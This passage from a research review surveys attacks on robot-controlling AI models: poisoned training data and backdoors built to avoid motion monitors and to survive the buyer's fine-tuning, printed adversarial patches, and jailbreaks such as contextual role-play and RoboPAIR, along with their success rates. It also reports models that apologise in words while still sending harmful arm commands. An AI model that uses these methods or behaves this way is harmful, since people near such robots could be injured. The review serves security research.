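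The physical tests also help explain why the plain-poisoning baselines in *BadVLA* did so badly. When the altered demonstrations contained random movements, SmolVLA completed only 69 to 79 per cent of its tasks without the trigger, and the attack success rate was about 70 per cent. When the wrong movements followed one consistent rule, both rates rose to about 90 per cent.

To use this backdoor, an attacker must get altered recordings into the fine-tuning data and later set the pose of the arm. Guo and colleagues envisage a maintenance technician doing the latter while recalibrating the joints. A technician could sabotage a robot in simpler ways, but a pose leaves no evidence for an investigator to find. The attack favours poses close to the normal one because people are less likely to notice them, but they are also more likely to occur by accident, which could expose the backdoor early.

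### Harm in a movement that looks normal

An arm that picks up the wrong object or opens its gripper in mid-air is easy to spot, both while the robot is working and in a recording of a poisoned demonstration. The attack in *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) instead made the gripper miss its target by a small distance, an error robots often make without any attacker.

The method exploits the steady drift that can build up within an action chunk, the series of actions a robot carries out before it uses a new image. An error of 1 millimetre per action adds up to 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 actions. The attacker needs access only to the training data, not to the model, and alters just the final approach to the object.

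A constant error would start with a jump in speed, which a motion monitor could detect. Xu and colleagues therefore scale the error by a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with zero slope and curvature at both ends. This makes the deviation start smoothly, but it may still end abruptly. Each action is a change of position, so it acts like a speed, and the extra speed is greatest when the altered stretch ends. If the demonstration continues after that, the extra speed vanishes in a single step.

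The researchers altered one of the 50 demonstrations for each LIBERO task and tested π0 and VLA-Adapter, a small model with half a billion parameters. The averages over the four suites were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Clean success, unpoisoned | Clean success, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| π0 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 |

Attack success here is the share of the backdoored robot's normal success rate that it loses when the trigger appears, so failures that would have happened anyway don't inflate the figure. VLA-Adapter still completed about 6.5 per cent of its tasks with the trigger in view.

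Other tests support the explanation based on chunks. The attack was much stronger when the model predicted chunks of four actions instead of one action at a time, but longer chunks added little. A smooth error did about as much damage as a sudden one, so an attacker can disguise the error with almost no loss of effect. Halving the number of poisoned demonstrations left some tasks with none, and attack success dropped sharply, as it had with GoBA.

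The drift in the robot's movement may be hard to notice, but the trigger is a noticeable coloured mark that appears in the camera image only as the gripper closes in on the object. An attacker would have to control the camera feed or make the mark appear at the right second. All the tests ran in simulation, and they measured how often the robot failed, not how often a person or a monitor noticed the drift. The evidence that it escapes notice comes mainly from images and movement paths from one task.

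### Bending the path from noise to motion

Flow-matching models such as π0 have no action tokens for an attacker to relabel, so *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks the steps that turn random noise into a movement. The early steps determine roughly where the arm will go, and the later ones refine the movement. The attacker trains the model so that a visible trigger steers only the early steps towards a wrong movement. The later steps then work normally and produce a smooth movement to the wrong place.

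An extra term in the training loss makes the result harder to detect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o^+)\| - \|v_\theta(A^\tau,o)\|\,\Big|$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the direction in which the network moves the partly refined actions $A^\tau$, $o$ is an ordinary observation and $o^+$ is the same observation with the trigger. The term keeps the length of each step close to normal but does not constrain its direction. In one bowl task, the arm's speed peaked at about three times its normal maximum without this term and stayed close to normal with it. (An and colleagues give the normal peak as 6 to 7 metres a second, which is too fast for a table-top arm, so only the ratio is informative.) Removing the term hardly changed the attack's success.

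The triggers are things that belong in a room, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a person in a plaid shirt. For comparison, An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0 and gave it the same triggers. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed with the trigger in view, for the version of FlowHijack that makes the gripper miss narrowly.

| Suite | Object state, FlowHijack | Object state, BadVLA | Background, FlowHijack | Background, BadVLA |
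|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.1 | 13.4 | 100 | 15.3 |
| Object | 73.1 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 11.2 | 100 | 11.7 |
| Long | 64.4 | 62.2 | 88.9 | 67.1 |

An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA can't separate the features of triggered and clean scenes when they differ only in which way up a cup is, because the vision network has learned to treat such scenes as nearly the same. This explanation fits the Spatial and Goal suites but not the Object suite, where the two attacks did about equally well. On the Long suite, the backdoored model also failed about 18 per cent of its tasks without a trigger.

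The backdoor was quite specific. On the Goal suite, a cup that stood upright or lay on its side led to failure in only about 10 per cent of runs. A trigger of this kind can occur without the attacker being near the robot, but one common enough to do so may also appear while the owner is still testing the model.

Checking where a movement ends catches some of these attacks. When An and colleagues rejected movements that ended more than 10 centimetres from the target, attack success fell from 100 to 17.8 per cent for a version that drives the arm to a fixed pose. For the version that narrowly misses the target, it fell only to 82.2 per cent. They also describe two cases on a physical arm but give no success rates. In one, a white bag in the background made the gripper stop short of an ink bottle and close on nothing.

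### Surviving the buyer's own training

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on the owner's own clean recordings may not remove a backdoor. After 10,000 steps of clean training, FlowHijack's attack success fell from 100 to 67.7 per cent on the Goal suite and from 73.3 to 55.6 per cent on the Spatial suite. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues tried to build a backdoor that such training would barely affect.

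They first measured which parts of a model change when users fine-tune it. The simplest of their three measures is the average change in a part's weights,

$$D_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\big|\theta_{i,p}^{\text{after}}-\theta_{i,p}^{\text{before}}\big|$$

where part $i$ of the network has $N_i$ weights $\theta_{i,p}$. Another measure gives more weight to changes that affect the training loss, and the third compares the part's internal signals before and after. In OpenVLA-OFT, the vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, which produces the movements, and the component that takes in the joint readings. This is plausible, since a new robot or task requires new movements, while a cup still looks like a cup.

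The attacker freezes the parts that usually change and trains only the stable ones, on a mixture of clean demonstrations and demonstrations in which a trigger object accompanies the wrong behaviour. Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor with 90 LIBERO tasks and then played the part of the user, fine-tuning the model on clean demonstrations from the four usual suites. These are the averages for OpenVLA after that training, in per cent, with attack success calculated by BadVLA's formula:

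| Where the backdoor was | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable parts | 95.0 | 3.1 | 95.3 |
| Whole model | 92.2 | 53.3 | 42.2 |
| Parts that change most | 85.3 | 82.9 | 10.8 |
| BadVLA, for comparison | 87.1 | 62.2 | 31.7 |

The same poisoning went from almost ineffective to almost completely effective depending on which weights stored it. But location can't be the whole explanation, because clean training removed most of BadVLA's effect even though BadVLA starts by altering the projector, which is one of the stable parts. BadVLA never teaches the model a particular wrong movement, which may make its backdoor easier to disturb.

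The method also worked on π0.5, with 85.9 per cent attack success, but it reduced normal performance more. Without the trigger, the backdoored model completed about 91 per cent of its tasks, compared with 97 per cent for a clean model. On a physical Franka arm, attack success averaged 79.8 per cent over three tasks. This is weaker evidence than the simulated results because the robot's task success rate was only 28.3 per cent even without the trigger, falling to 5.3 per cent with it.

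Clean fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. However, the backdoor's survival depends on the user barely changing the vision and language parts. Heavily retraining those parts might remove it, but could also erase some of the general knowledge that made the model worth downloading.

### Robots built from separate modules

When a language model writes a robot's plan and other software carries it out, an attacker can place a backdoor between them. *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studied robots in which a planner passes the names of objects to a vision model, which then finds their positions. The attack inserts an extra model that swaps the names when a trigger object, a compact disc in one demonstration, is in view, so a robot told to put the rubbish in the bin tries to put the bin in the rubbish instead.

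This attacker doesn't need the training data or the weights of any model in the robot, but does need to install software inside the robot's control system, for instance as the contractor who builds it. Someone with that access could probably tamper with the commands directly, so the attack is close to ordinary hacking. In one version, the extra model is an ordinary vision-language model given hidden instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to train it. Examining the planner's weights would not reveal the attack, but reviewing the software would show an extra component. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a physical UR3e arm with 18 instructions. When Guo and colleagues later used it as a comparison on their own arm, the robot failed in 36 to 71 per cent of trials.

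A planner can also carry the backdoor in its own weights. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, fine-tuned three language models of the time, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2, to make bad decisions in driving and household tasks. They compared three kinds of trigger:

- A rare word in the planner's input worked every time in both driving tests, but the attacker must be able to alter that input while the system runs.
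- A scene, such as a grey bin in front of the car, needs no such access. It worked in 74 to 100 per cent of cases in a motorway simulator and in 36 to 86 per cent on descriptions of real traffic. It also caused false alarms, in up to 42 per cent of scenes that resembled the trigger.
- A planted entry in the database that the planner consults contains true information plus the trigger word. On the traffic data, the planner retrieved the entry only 35.5 per cent of the time, but whenever it did, the attack worked.

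In a household simulator, the scene trigger made the planner put a knife on the bed in 85 per cent of tests. These planners worked from written descriptions, so they never had to recognise the trigger in an image.

*BEAT* (2025) studies backdoors in planners that take images as input, where a trigger object such as a knife looks different from every angle. Ordinary training on a mix of scenes with and without the trigger worked poorly. In the worst case, InternVL3, an open vision-language model, behaved as if it had seen the trigger in 81.3 per cent of scenes without one. A second round of training reduced these false activations to zero by using pairs of scenes that were identical except for the trigger object, and teaching the planner to prefer the attacker's task when the trigger was present and the user's task when it was absent.

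After this training, the two open models that *BEAT* tested achieved the attacker's goal in 59.2 to 80.8 per cent of simulated household scenes. The goal was to put the knife on the sofa in one simulator and to drop a vase on the floor in the other. The same planners completed 18 to 34 per cent of their ordinary tasks. Planners fine-tuned without the backdoor completed 17 to 32 per cent, so a user comparing the two would have no reason for suspicion. The backdoored planners were probably so much better at the attacker's task because it was always the same in each simulator.

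These attacks require control at two different times:

| Type of backdoor | Before the robot starts work | While it works |
|---|---|---|
| Extra module | The software between planner and vision | An object in view |
| Word | The planner's fine-tuning | The planner's text input |
| Scene | The planner's fine-tuning | The surroundings, unless the scene occurs by itself |
| Planted knowledge | The planner's fine-tuning and its database | Nothing, if a matching scene occurs |
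| Object seen by the planner | The planner's fine-tuning | An object in view, unless it is there already |

### Who could put a poisoned model into use

All of these attacks assume that robot builders rely on other people's data, models or software, and they largely do. OpenVLA's developers built on a language model and recordings made by others. Attack researchers also build on existing models. An and colleagues started from π0, and Zhou and colleagues started from three published robot models. A flaw introduced at any stage can reach everyone who later builds on that work.

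It is less certain that an attacker could get into the chain at the point each study assumes. Guo and colleagues and *SilentDrift* assume an attacker who only has to contribute recordings, which sounds easiest. But both studies poisoned small fine-tuning sets, which an owner often records in-house. Public collections are more open but far larger. At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, an attacker would have to alter 40,000 recordings in a pool of 2 million. The tests don't show whether a handful would be enough in a pool of that size.

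Publishing a poisoned variant of a well-known model takes less access, and FlowHijack, *BEAT* and Jiao and colleagues all assume this route. The attacker then has to attract users. In *BEAT*, the two open planners completed 0 or 1 per cent of the household tasks before fine-tuning, so even a version that completes 18 per cent might tempt people to download it. The backdoor that survives fine-tuning requires control of a base model before its release. Few people have that control, and anyone else would have to break into a developer's systems or pass off an altered copy as the original, but a single success could affect every robot built on the model.

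The researchers made all the poisoned models in these studies themselves. The case for a supply-chain threat therefore rests on how people share robot models and on laboratory results, not on a documented attack. The studies also don't show that public models are clean, since none of them tested a sample of the models in circulation. Such a survey would be difficult, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to try a vast number of objects, words and starting poses.

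## Whether attacks carry over to other models and real robots

Researchers first showed most of these attacks on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. An attack that works there may depend on quirks of that model or on a simulated camera that always gets a clean view. An attacker with access to another model's weights can repeat the method on that model. Without that access, the attacker may have to reuse a patch made for a different model, which is much harder.

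### Nine attacks on three models

In AttackVLA (November 2025), Li and colleagues ran nine attacks on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST in all four LIBERO suites, then tried three of them on a Franka arm. The table gives average success rates in simulation, in per cent, and omits some backdoor variants.

| Attack | Counts as success if | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-discrepancy patch | the task fails | 100.00 | 39.45 | – |
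| Wrong-direction patch | the task fails | 94.15 | 43.55 | – |
| Chosen-value patch | the task fails | 100.00 | 54.65 | 24.75 |
| PGD, an older image attack | the arm stays still | 17.00 | 20.10 | 2.45 |
| FreezeVLA | the arm stays still | 95.40 | 73.32 | 59.80 |
| RoboGCG (adversarial text) | the arm stays still | 79.05 | 6.92 | 0.00 |
| BadVLA, mug as trigger | the task fails | 98.05 | 98.30 | 98.65 |
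| TabVLA, visual trigger | the arm stays still | 97.00 | 73.75 | 94.00 |
| TabVLA, word trigger | the arm stays still | 94.50 | 95.00 | 95.25 |
| BackdoorVLA | the robot performs the attacker's sequence | 75.35 | 51.63 | 48.23 |

Li and colleagues seem to have rebuilt each attack for each model. Two patches were ruled out for π0-FAST because it lacks action bins, but that would not have prevented them from reusing a finished patch. The table therefore shows how well a method works on a new model when the attacker has full access to that model.

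Patches, frozen images and adversarial text are weaker against π0-FAST than against OpenVLA, while the BadVLA and TabVLA backdoors mostly stay above 90 per cent. This makes sense because an attacker who plants a backdoor trains the model to respond to the trigger, whatever the model's output format, whereas a patch has to exploit something the model has already learned. But Li and colleagues poisoned each model separately, so their results don't show that a backdoor can carry over from one model to another.

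The FreezeVLA row is probably not an independent repeat. Its three averages match those in the original FreezeVLA paper, which measured the share of altered images that froze the model, not the share of whole runs in which the arm stayed still.

### Failures that would have happened anyway

Li and colleagues' untargeted measure doesn't subtract ordinary failures, so some of the patch scores may consist largely of them. They don't report how often the unpoisoned models fail with no patch in view, so the table uses the nearest substitute, the failure rate of their BackdoorVLA models when the triggers are absent. It compares this with the failure rate under the chosen-value patch, in per cent.

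| Suite | SpatialVLA, patch | SpatialVLA, no attack | π0-FAST, patch | π0-FAST, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 23.6 | 24.0 | 14.4 | 17.0 |
| Spatial | 60.0 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
| Goal | 36.0 | 29.0 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Long | 99.0 | 81.0 | 42.8 | 45.0 |
| Average | 54.65 | 39.0 | 24.75 | 24.5 |

On this comparison, the patch had no overall effect on π0-FAST, and on SpatialVLA it did clear harm mainly in the Spatial and Long suites. SpatialVLA's failure rate under the largest-discrepancy patch, 39.45 per cent, is also almost exactly its ordinary failure rate. The substitute baseline is imperfect, because planting a backdoor may have made the models worse at their normal tasks. Han and colleagues measured a failure rate of 14.5 per cent for an unpoisoned π0-FAST. Against that baseline, the patch would account for about 10 percentage points of the model's failure rate.

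The OpenVLA result is much more reliable. The backdoored model failed only 12 per cent of tasks without the triggers but 100 per cent with the patch, so the patch must have caused most of those failures. Ordinary failures also can't explain much of the FreezeVLA and RoboGCG scores, since a robot that does its task badly rarely stays still for the whole run.

### Whether the action format explains the difference

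Li and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the action tokeniser, the component that converts movements into tokens and back. In their view, simple bins like OpenVLA's make a model easier to attack, and π0-FAST's compressed tokens make it harder.

Their results only partly fit this. They class SpatialVLA as a model that also uses bins, but the adversarial text that froze OpenVLA in 79 per cent of trials froze SpatialVLA in only 7 per cent. The largest-discrepancy patch also had far less effect on SpatialVLA. Something other than the use of bins must explain these differences.

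Han and colleagues' patches, made with an image generator, are stronger evidence against the explanation. π0-FAST failed 20.8 per cent of its tasks with a harmless picture in view and 100 per cent, in every suite, with the optimised version. The result was the same when the attacker saw only the model's actions. Compressed tokens therefore don't protect a model from a patch made for it. In the same tests, π0-FAST failed 58.0 per cent of tasks under the chosen-value patch, more than twice the rate in AttackVLA, so the outcome depends heavily on how each group carries out the attack.

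OpenVLA-OFT has no action tokens, yet it failed most of its LIBERO-Long tasks under the patch in Wu and colleagues' recovery experiment. Changing the output format can block an attack whose objective refers to action bins, but the attacker can choose another objective. Li and colleagues compared three models that also differ in their training data, cameras and underlying language models, so their comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect.

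### Forcing a whole sequence of actions

BackdoorVLA is Li and colleagues' own attack. The attacker replaces some training demonstrations with ones that contain a chosen object, a chosen word in the instruction and a complete sequence of actions for another task. When both triggers are present, the robot must carry out that sequence from start to finish. At a poisoning rate of 4 per cent, it did so in 58.4 per cent of simulated trials, averaged over three models and four suites. (The paper gives π0-FAST's average as 48.2 per cent in one place and 43.2 in another; the lower figure would reduce the overall average to 56.7.)

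Success varied widely around the average. The attack succeeded in 81.5 per cent of trials on the Object suite but only 28.1 per cent on the Long suite. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the Long suite's varied tasks, which a few poisoned demonstrations can't cover. OpenVLA's results support this explanation, since raising the poisoning rate from 2 to 10 per cent increased attack success on the Long suite from 7.8 to 49.4 per cent.

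How well a robot performs ordinary tasks also limits what an attacker can make it do. SpatialVLA performed the attacker's sequence in 21 per cent of Long trials and completed only 19 per cent of its normal Long tasks.

Adding the object to the word lowered the success rate from 66.7 to 58.4 per cent, and the object alone achieved 46.2 per cent. On the Goal suite, the object alone worked in only 5.3 per cent of trials on OpenVLA and 2.2 per cent on π0-FAST. But in the earlier DropVLA tests, a mark in the image was more reliable than a word when there were few poisoned examples, so neither type of trigger is better in every case.

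### Patches made on a different model

An attacker who can't get the target's weights can optimise a patch on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are available, and hope that it also works on the target. This should be possible if the two models represent images in similar ways. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, express the idea as a linear relation between the surrogate's image features $f_s$ and the target's features $f_t$:

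$$f_t(x) = f_s(x)A + e(x)$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix and $e(x)$ is the part that the matrix fails to predict. Suppose a patch changes the surrogate's features by $\Delta_s$ and the target's by $\Delta_t$, and changes the unpredicted part by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\|\Delta_t\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta_s\| - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the factor by which $A$ scales the direction it shrinks most. A large enough change in the surrogate must therefore also change the target, unless $A$ nearly erases some direction. In Lu and colleagues' measurements, a linear map explained about 65 per cent of the variation in the target's features, which leaves a substantial unpredicted part. The bound also concerns only features, and a change in features doesn't have to spoil the movement.

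Their attack, UPA-RFAS, pushes the surrogate's features away from their normal values and draws its attention to the patch. A patch made on OpenVLA reduced the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent. For versions trained on one suite each, the average fell from 97 to 43.5 per cent. But π0's success rate fell only from 92 to 86 per cent. Han and colleagues later found similarly weak transfer to π0-FAST, which failed 26.0 per cent of tasks under UPA-RFAS, only about five points more than with a harmless picture.

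These results suggest that shared ancestry matters more for attack transfer than a shared output format. The patch still worked on OpenVLA-OFT, which descends from OpenVLA but produces actions differently. π0, by contrast, has a different underlying model and different training data. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) builds on this idea with an attack that uses only the vision-language model from which the target VLA was developed. If such an attack works well, a company that keeps its robot model secret may still be vulnerable if it built that model from a public one.

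In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for a weakness that all VLAs might share. They argue that a model must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the internal signal from the real arm and imitates an arm, so the model plans from the wrong starting point. The table shows average failure rates, in per cent, for patches made on the OpenVLA version trained for the Spatial suite. UniVLA and CronusVLA are two other VLAs with different action formats.

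| Target | No patch | Random noise | Largest-discrepancy patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 5.1 | 6.9 | 18.4 | 73.6 |
| CronusVLA | 8.3 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 21.1 |

VLA-Hijack transfers well to UniVLA but poorly to CronusVLA, which uses several successive images where OpenVLA uses one. The headline transfer rate of 61.64 per cent also includes three other versions of OpenVLA, which failed almost every run under attack. The average for UniVLA and CronusVLA alone is 47.3 per cent.

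Fu and colleagues also cite the effect of a plain picture of a robot arm as support for their explanation. On average, the picture caused more failures than any earlier attack did with patches made from real recordings (23.5 per cent, compared with 21.0 for the best of them). But without one of the 12 target models, both averages are 19.6 per cent, so the picture's effect is weak evidence that VLAs in general depend on seeing their arm.

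The older attacks may also have done unusually badly in that comparison. In Wang and colleagues' original tests, the largest-discrepancy patch made from real recordings made OpenVLA fail every run. In Fu and colleagues' repeat, OpenVLA failed only 28 to 49 per cent of runs, depending on the suite, about as often as with random noise. A shorter search for the patch in the repeat could explain the gap, but the two papers don't show whether it does.

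### What a random patch reveals

The object-associated patch of November 2026 transferred more widely. Liu and colleagues optimised it on FastWAM, placed it under an object the robot had to handle, and tested it on four other models without changing it further. Each figure is the percentage of 400 simulated tasks the robot completed, for the version of the patch based on the angle between internal representations.

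| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 |

FastWAM lost 33.25 points to the random square alone, more than half of the 63 it lost to the optimised patch. LaWAM, another world action model, lost only 6.75 points to the random square and 62.25 to the optimised patch. Most of LaWAM's loss therefore came from the optimisation, even though the attacker had never used that model. Without the random square as a comparison, the two models would seem about equally vulnerable, and for the same reason.

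π0's fall to 26 per cent contrasts sharply with its 86 per cent under the patch that Lu and colleagues made on OpenVLA. Placement seems to explain part of the difference. With Liu and colleagues' patch elsewhere on the table, π0 completed 50.5 to 82.5 per cent of its tasks. The choice of surrogate may matter too. When they rebuilt UPA-RFAS on FastWAM and put that patch under the object, π0's success fell to 49 per cent.

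All five models received images of the same simulated scenes, and Liu and colleagues optimised the patch on images from that simulator. Their results show that the patch transfers between models and tasks, but not that it would work in an unfamiliar room. They also printed the patch and report that it disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

Redirecting an unknown model to a different task is harder still. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested patches that make a robot carry out a task other than the one instructed. Such patches succeeded in at most 12 per cent of trials when transferred between variants of InstructVLA, another VLA.

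### Printed patches and backdoors on real arms

Wang and colleagues tested their largest-discrepancy patch on a UR10e arm in 100 trials of grasping, placing and other handling tasks, and report an attack success rate of over 43 per cent. They don't say how often the arm failed without the patch, so we can't tell how much harm the patch did. If the arm already failed 40 per cent of the time, for example, the patch did almost none.

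AttackVLA's physical patch result has the same problem. Li and colleagues printed a chosen-value patch from their simulation, placed it in front of a Franka arm run by π0-FAST, and recorded failures in 42.5 per cent of 200 trials. Their backdoored model failed 40 per cent of the time without its trigger. If an unpoisoned model failed equally often, the patch added only 2.5 percentage points. With 200 trials, chance alone could shift the measured rate by about seven points in either direction.

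The backdoor results from the same arm are easier to interpret. TabVLA succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. BackdoorVLA made the robot carry out the attacker's sequence in 50 per cent of trials, almost as often as the robot completed its own task. The robot is unlikely to perform that sequence by accident.

Two other groups measured the same tasks with and without the attack. Their results allow the same correction for ordinary failures as in *SilentDrift*, the share of normal success lost:

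$$L = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{attack}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition on each of two tasks. Their attacker sees only the first images of a run. Yang and colleagues placed their adversarial ball near a two-armed ALOHA robot and asked the robot to grab a roller. All figures are percentages.

| Task and attack | Clean success | Success under attack | Normal success lost |
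|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a pot, printed patch | 72 | 12 | 83 |
| Toy from one bowl to another, printed patch | 58 | 8 | 86 |
| Roller, RDT model, ball | 55 | 23 | 58 |
| Roller, π0, ball | 76 | 36 | 53 |

For AttackVLA's patch, the same formula gives a loss of only 4 per cent if clean success was 60 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues printed a patch made in simulation, while the patch in the bottle and toy tasks was presumably made using images of the scene it was meant for. All four comparisons are with unattacked runs, not with runs that included a plain ball or a random pattern, so some of the loss may come from having a strange object nearby, as the effect of a random square on FastWAM suggests.

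The task-redirection study provides the clearest evidence that a printed patch can steer a real arm. The researchers told an SO-101 arm to pick up a toy bee and tried to make it pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the arm succeeded in all 15 trials with the bee and in 93.3 per cent of trials when asked for the watch. With the patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, although it was still told to pick up the bee. A patch from a simpler attack achieved this in 4 of 15. These samples are too small to establish which patch is better, but the arm had made no wrong choices without a patch, so ordinary clumsiness is unlikely to explain eight of them. The researchers had adjusted the patch for the camera's perspective and the printer's colours, which may be necessary for control this precise.

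Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a Franka arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in the camera's view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This pattern makes an accidental failure unlikely, although they don't say how many times they ran the test. Lu and colleagues tested their patch on a real robot running a model they hadn't used to make the patch. The robot failed all nine runs, three on each of three tasks, but they don't report how often it succeeds without the patch. Their paper and Wang and colleagues' UR10e study also use "physical" for patches made from real recordings but tested in simulation, so high scores under that label don't come from a real arm.

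### Attacks outside the laboratory

The research teams carried out all of these attacks on robots they controlled. AttackVLA, VLA-Hijack and the studies by Lu, Liu, Han and their colleagues report no attacks by anyone else on robots in everyday use. This absence is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the studies tested models and didn't investigate accidents. A real attack could also be hard to recognise. If an arm already fails a quarter of its tasks, one more dropped cup will attract little attention. An investigator would also need the camera images from that moment to check whether a patch was in view.

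## Harmful and manipulated instructions

Besides patches and backdoors, the instructions themselves can cause harm, when a user orders a dangerous movement or someone tampers with the wording of a command. A robot run by a general language model has some protection because developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. But these models refuse far less often when they control a robot arm than in conversation, and most VLAs have no such training.

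### Why a refusal in words may not stop the arm

Safety training mostly uses text, and developers train a model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary sentences. A planner has to answer in another format, often with one field for the robot's spoken reply and another for commands to the control software. *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 apologized in the spoken reply but put the harmful movement in the commands. The arm carries out the commands regardless of the spoken reply.

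Zhang and colleagues express the problem with two checks. For an input $i$, $S_L(i)$ is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $S_A(i)$ is the same for the actions. A robot is robust only if, for every input,

$$S_L(i)\cdot S_A(i) = 1$$

A test on a chatbot measures only $S_L$, so the apology with a harmful movement attached ($S_L = 1$, $S_A = 0$) would pass as a refusal.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much the format of the requested answer alone affects whether models refuse harmful questions. They put each question to five models twice with the same image, asking once for an answer in words and once for a point on the relevant object or a box around it. A robot could use those coordinates to reach for the object. On questions about direct harm, the models refused 62.9 per cent of the requests for words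 and 19.4 per cent of the requests for coordinates. On 164 questions adapted from a set of robot-safety rules, they refused 43.8 and 12.7 per cent respectively.

Retraining one of the models supports the explanation that safety training is too narrow. When Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL to refuse in words only, the share of coordinate requests it refused on the robot questions fell from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. When they trained it to refuse requests for coordinates, that share rose to 71.3 per cent, and it also refused more often in words. No robot moved in these tests, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similar gap in software agents, whose safe behaviour in text didn't carry over to their use of tools.

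Refusal can also fail when the steps leading to a harmful outcome are each harmless. Lifting a cup of water, carrying it across a desk and tilting it are ordinary movements, but together they can ruin a computer beneath the cup. A planner that checks each step separately may not refuse any of them.

### The first robot jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues turned these weaknesses into three attacks, which need only the ability to talk to the robot:

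- A contextual jailbreak gives the model a role in which its usual rules seem not to apply.
- Safety misalignment exploits the gap between the reply and the commands, by insisting on a complete list of commands.
- Conceptual deception describes the physical steps without naming the harm they add up to.

One study tested several models with 277 harmful requests for a robot. GPT-4 Turbo produced the harmful actions for 25 per cent of the plain requests, and for 83, 66 and 65 per cent under the study's three attacks. Jailbreaks copied from chatbots succeeded less often than plain requests, at 1 to 14 per cent, because they caused the model to stop responding as a robot's controller. On physical arms, the study's attacks succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time on average, with 35 requests per attack, compared with 22.9 per cent for plain requests.

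A few months later, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, automated the search for wordings. They started from PAIR, a chatbot attack in which one language model proposes a wording, the target answers, and a third model scores the answer for harm. The first model then uses the score to improve its next attempt. PAIR often produced text about a harmful act, or code that called functions the robot didn't have, so their version, RoboPAIR, adds a fourth model that scores whether the robot could run the output. The search stops when both scores are high enough, or after ten rounds.

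Robey and colleagues tested seven harmful actions on each of three systems, with five trials per action. The table shows how many of the 35 trials on each system succeeded.

| Target | Attacker's access | Plain request | PAIR | Request with details left out | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | Full | 5 | 9 | 35 | 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Partial | 1 | 5 | 32 | 35 |
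| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog | Voice commands only | 3 | 17 | 34 | 35 |

RoboPAIR's automated search got the robot to comply every time, but an attacker hardly needed it. After the robot refused a plain request, it nearly always complied when the researchers asked again with fewer details about the situation.

The successful attacks differ in how close they came to causing harm. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, and no car moved. The robot dog carried out its commands, but some were harmful only in the imagined scenario. To "deliver a bomb", for example, it walked a short way and sat down.

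### Newer models in control of an arm

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a benchmark called RoboHarm. It has five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in water, and mixing two cleaning products that react dangerously. The researchers used little or no adversarial wording. They kept the model and the task the same and changed only the form of the answer. These are the refusal rates in text and in simulation, averaged over all models and tasks:

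| What the model had to produce | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73 |
| A written plan, as the controller of a robot | 84 |
| A program that calls ready-made robot skills | 25 |
| Gripper positions, based on camera images | 19 |
| Gripper positions, with the objects also named in text | 18 |
| Joint angles, based on camera images | 19 |

A model that sees only camera images may comply because it hasn't recognised the power bank. The fifth row shows a test of this explanation, in which the model received the same list of objects as in the text tests. The refusal rate stayed just as low. With that list, the models refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 written plans, but never when they controlled the gripper.

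Stabbing the doll is a partial exception to this pattern. Two Claude models never refused a user's written request about it, but when models controlled the robot from camera images, they refused this task more than any other. Training for text can therefore miss a case that a model refuses when it controls a robot.

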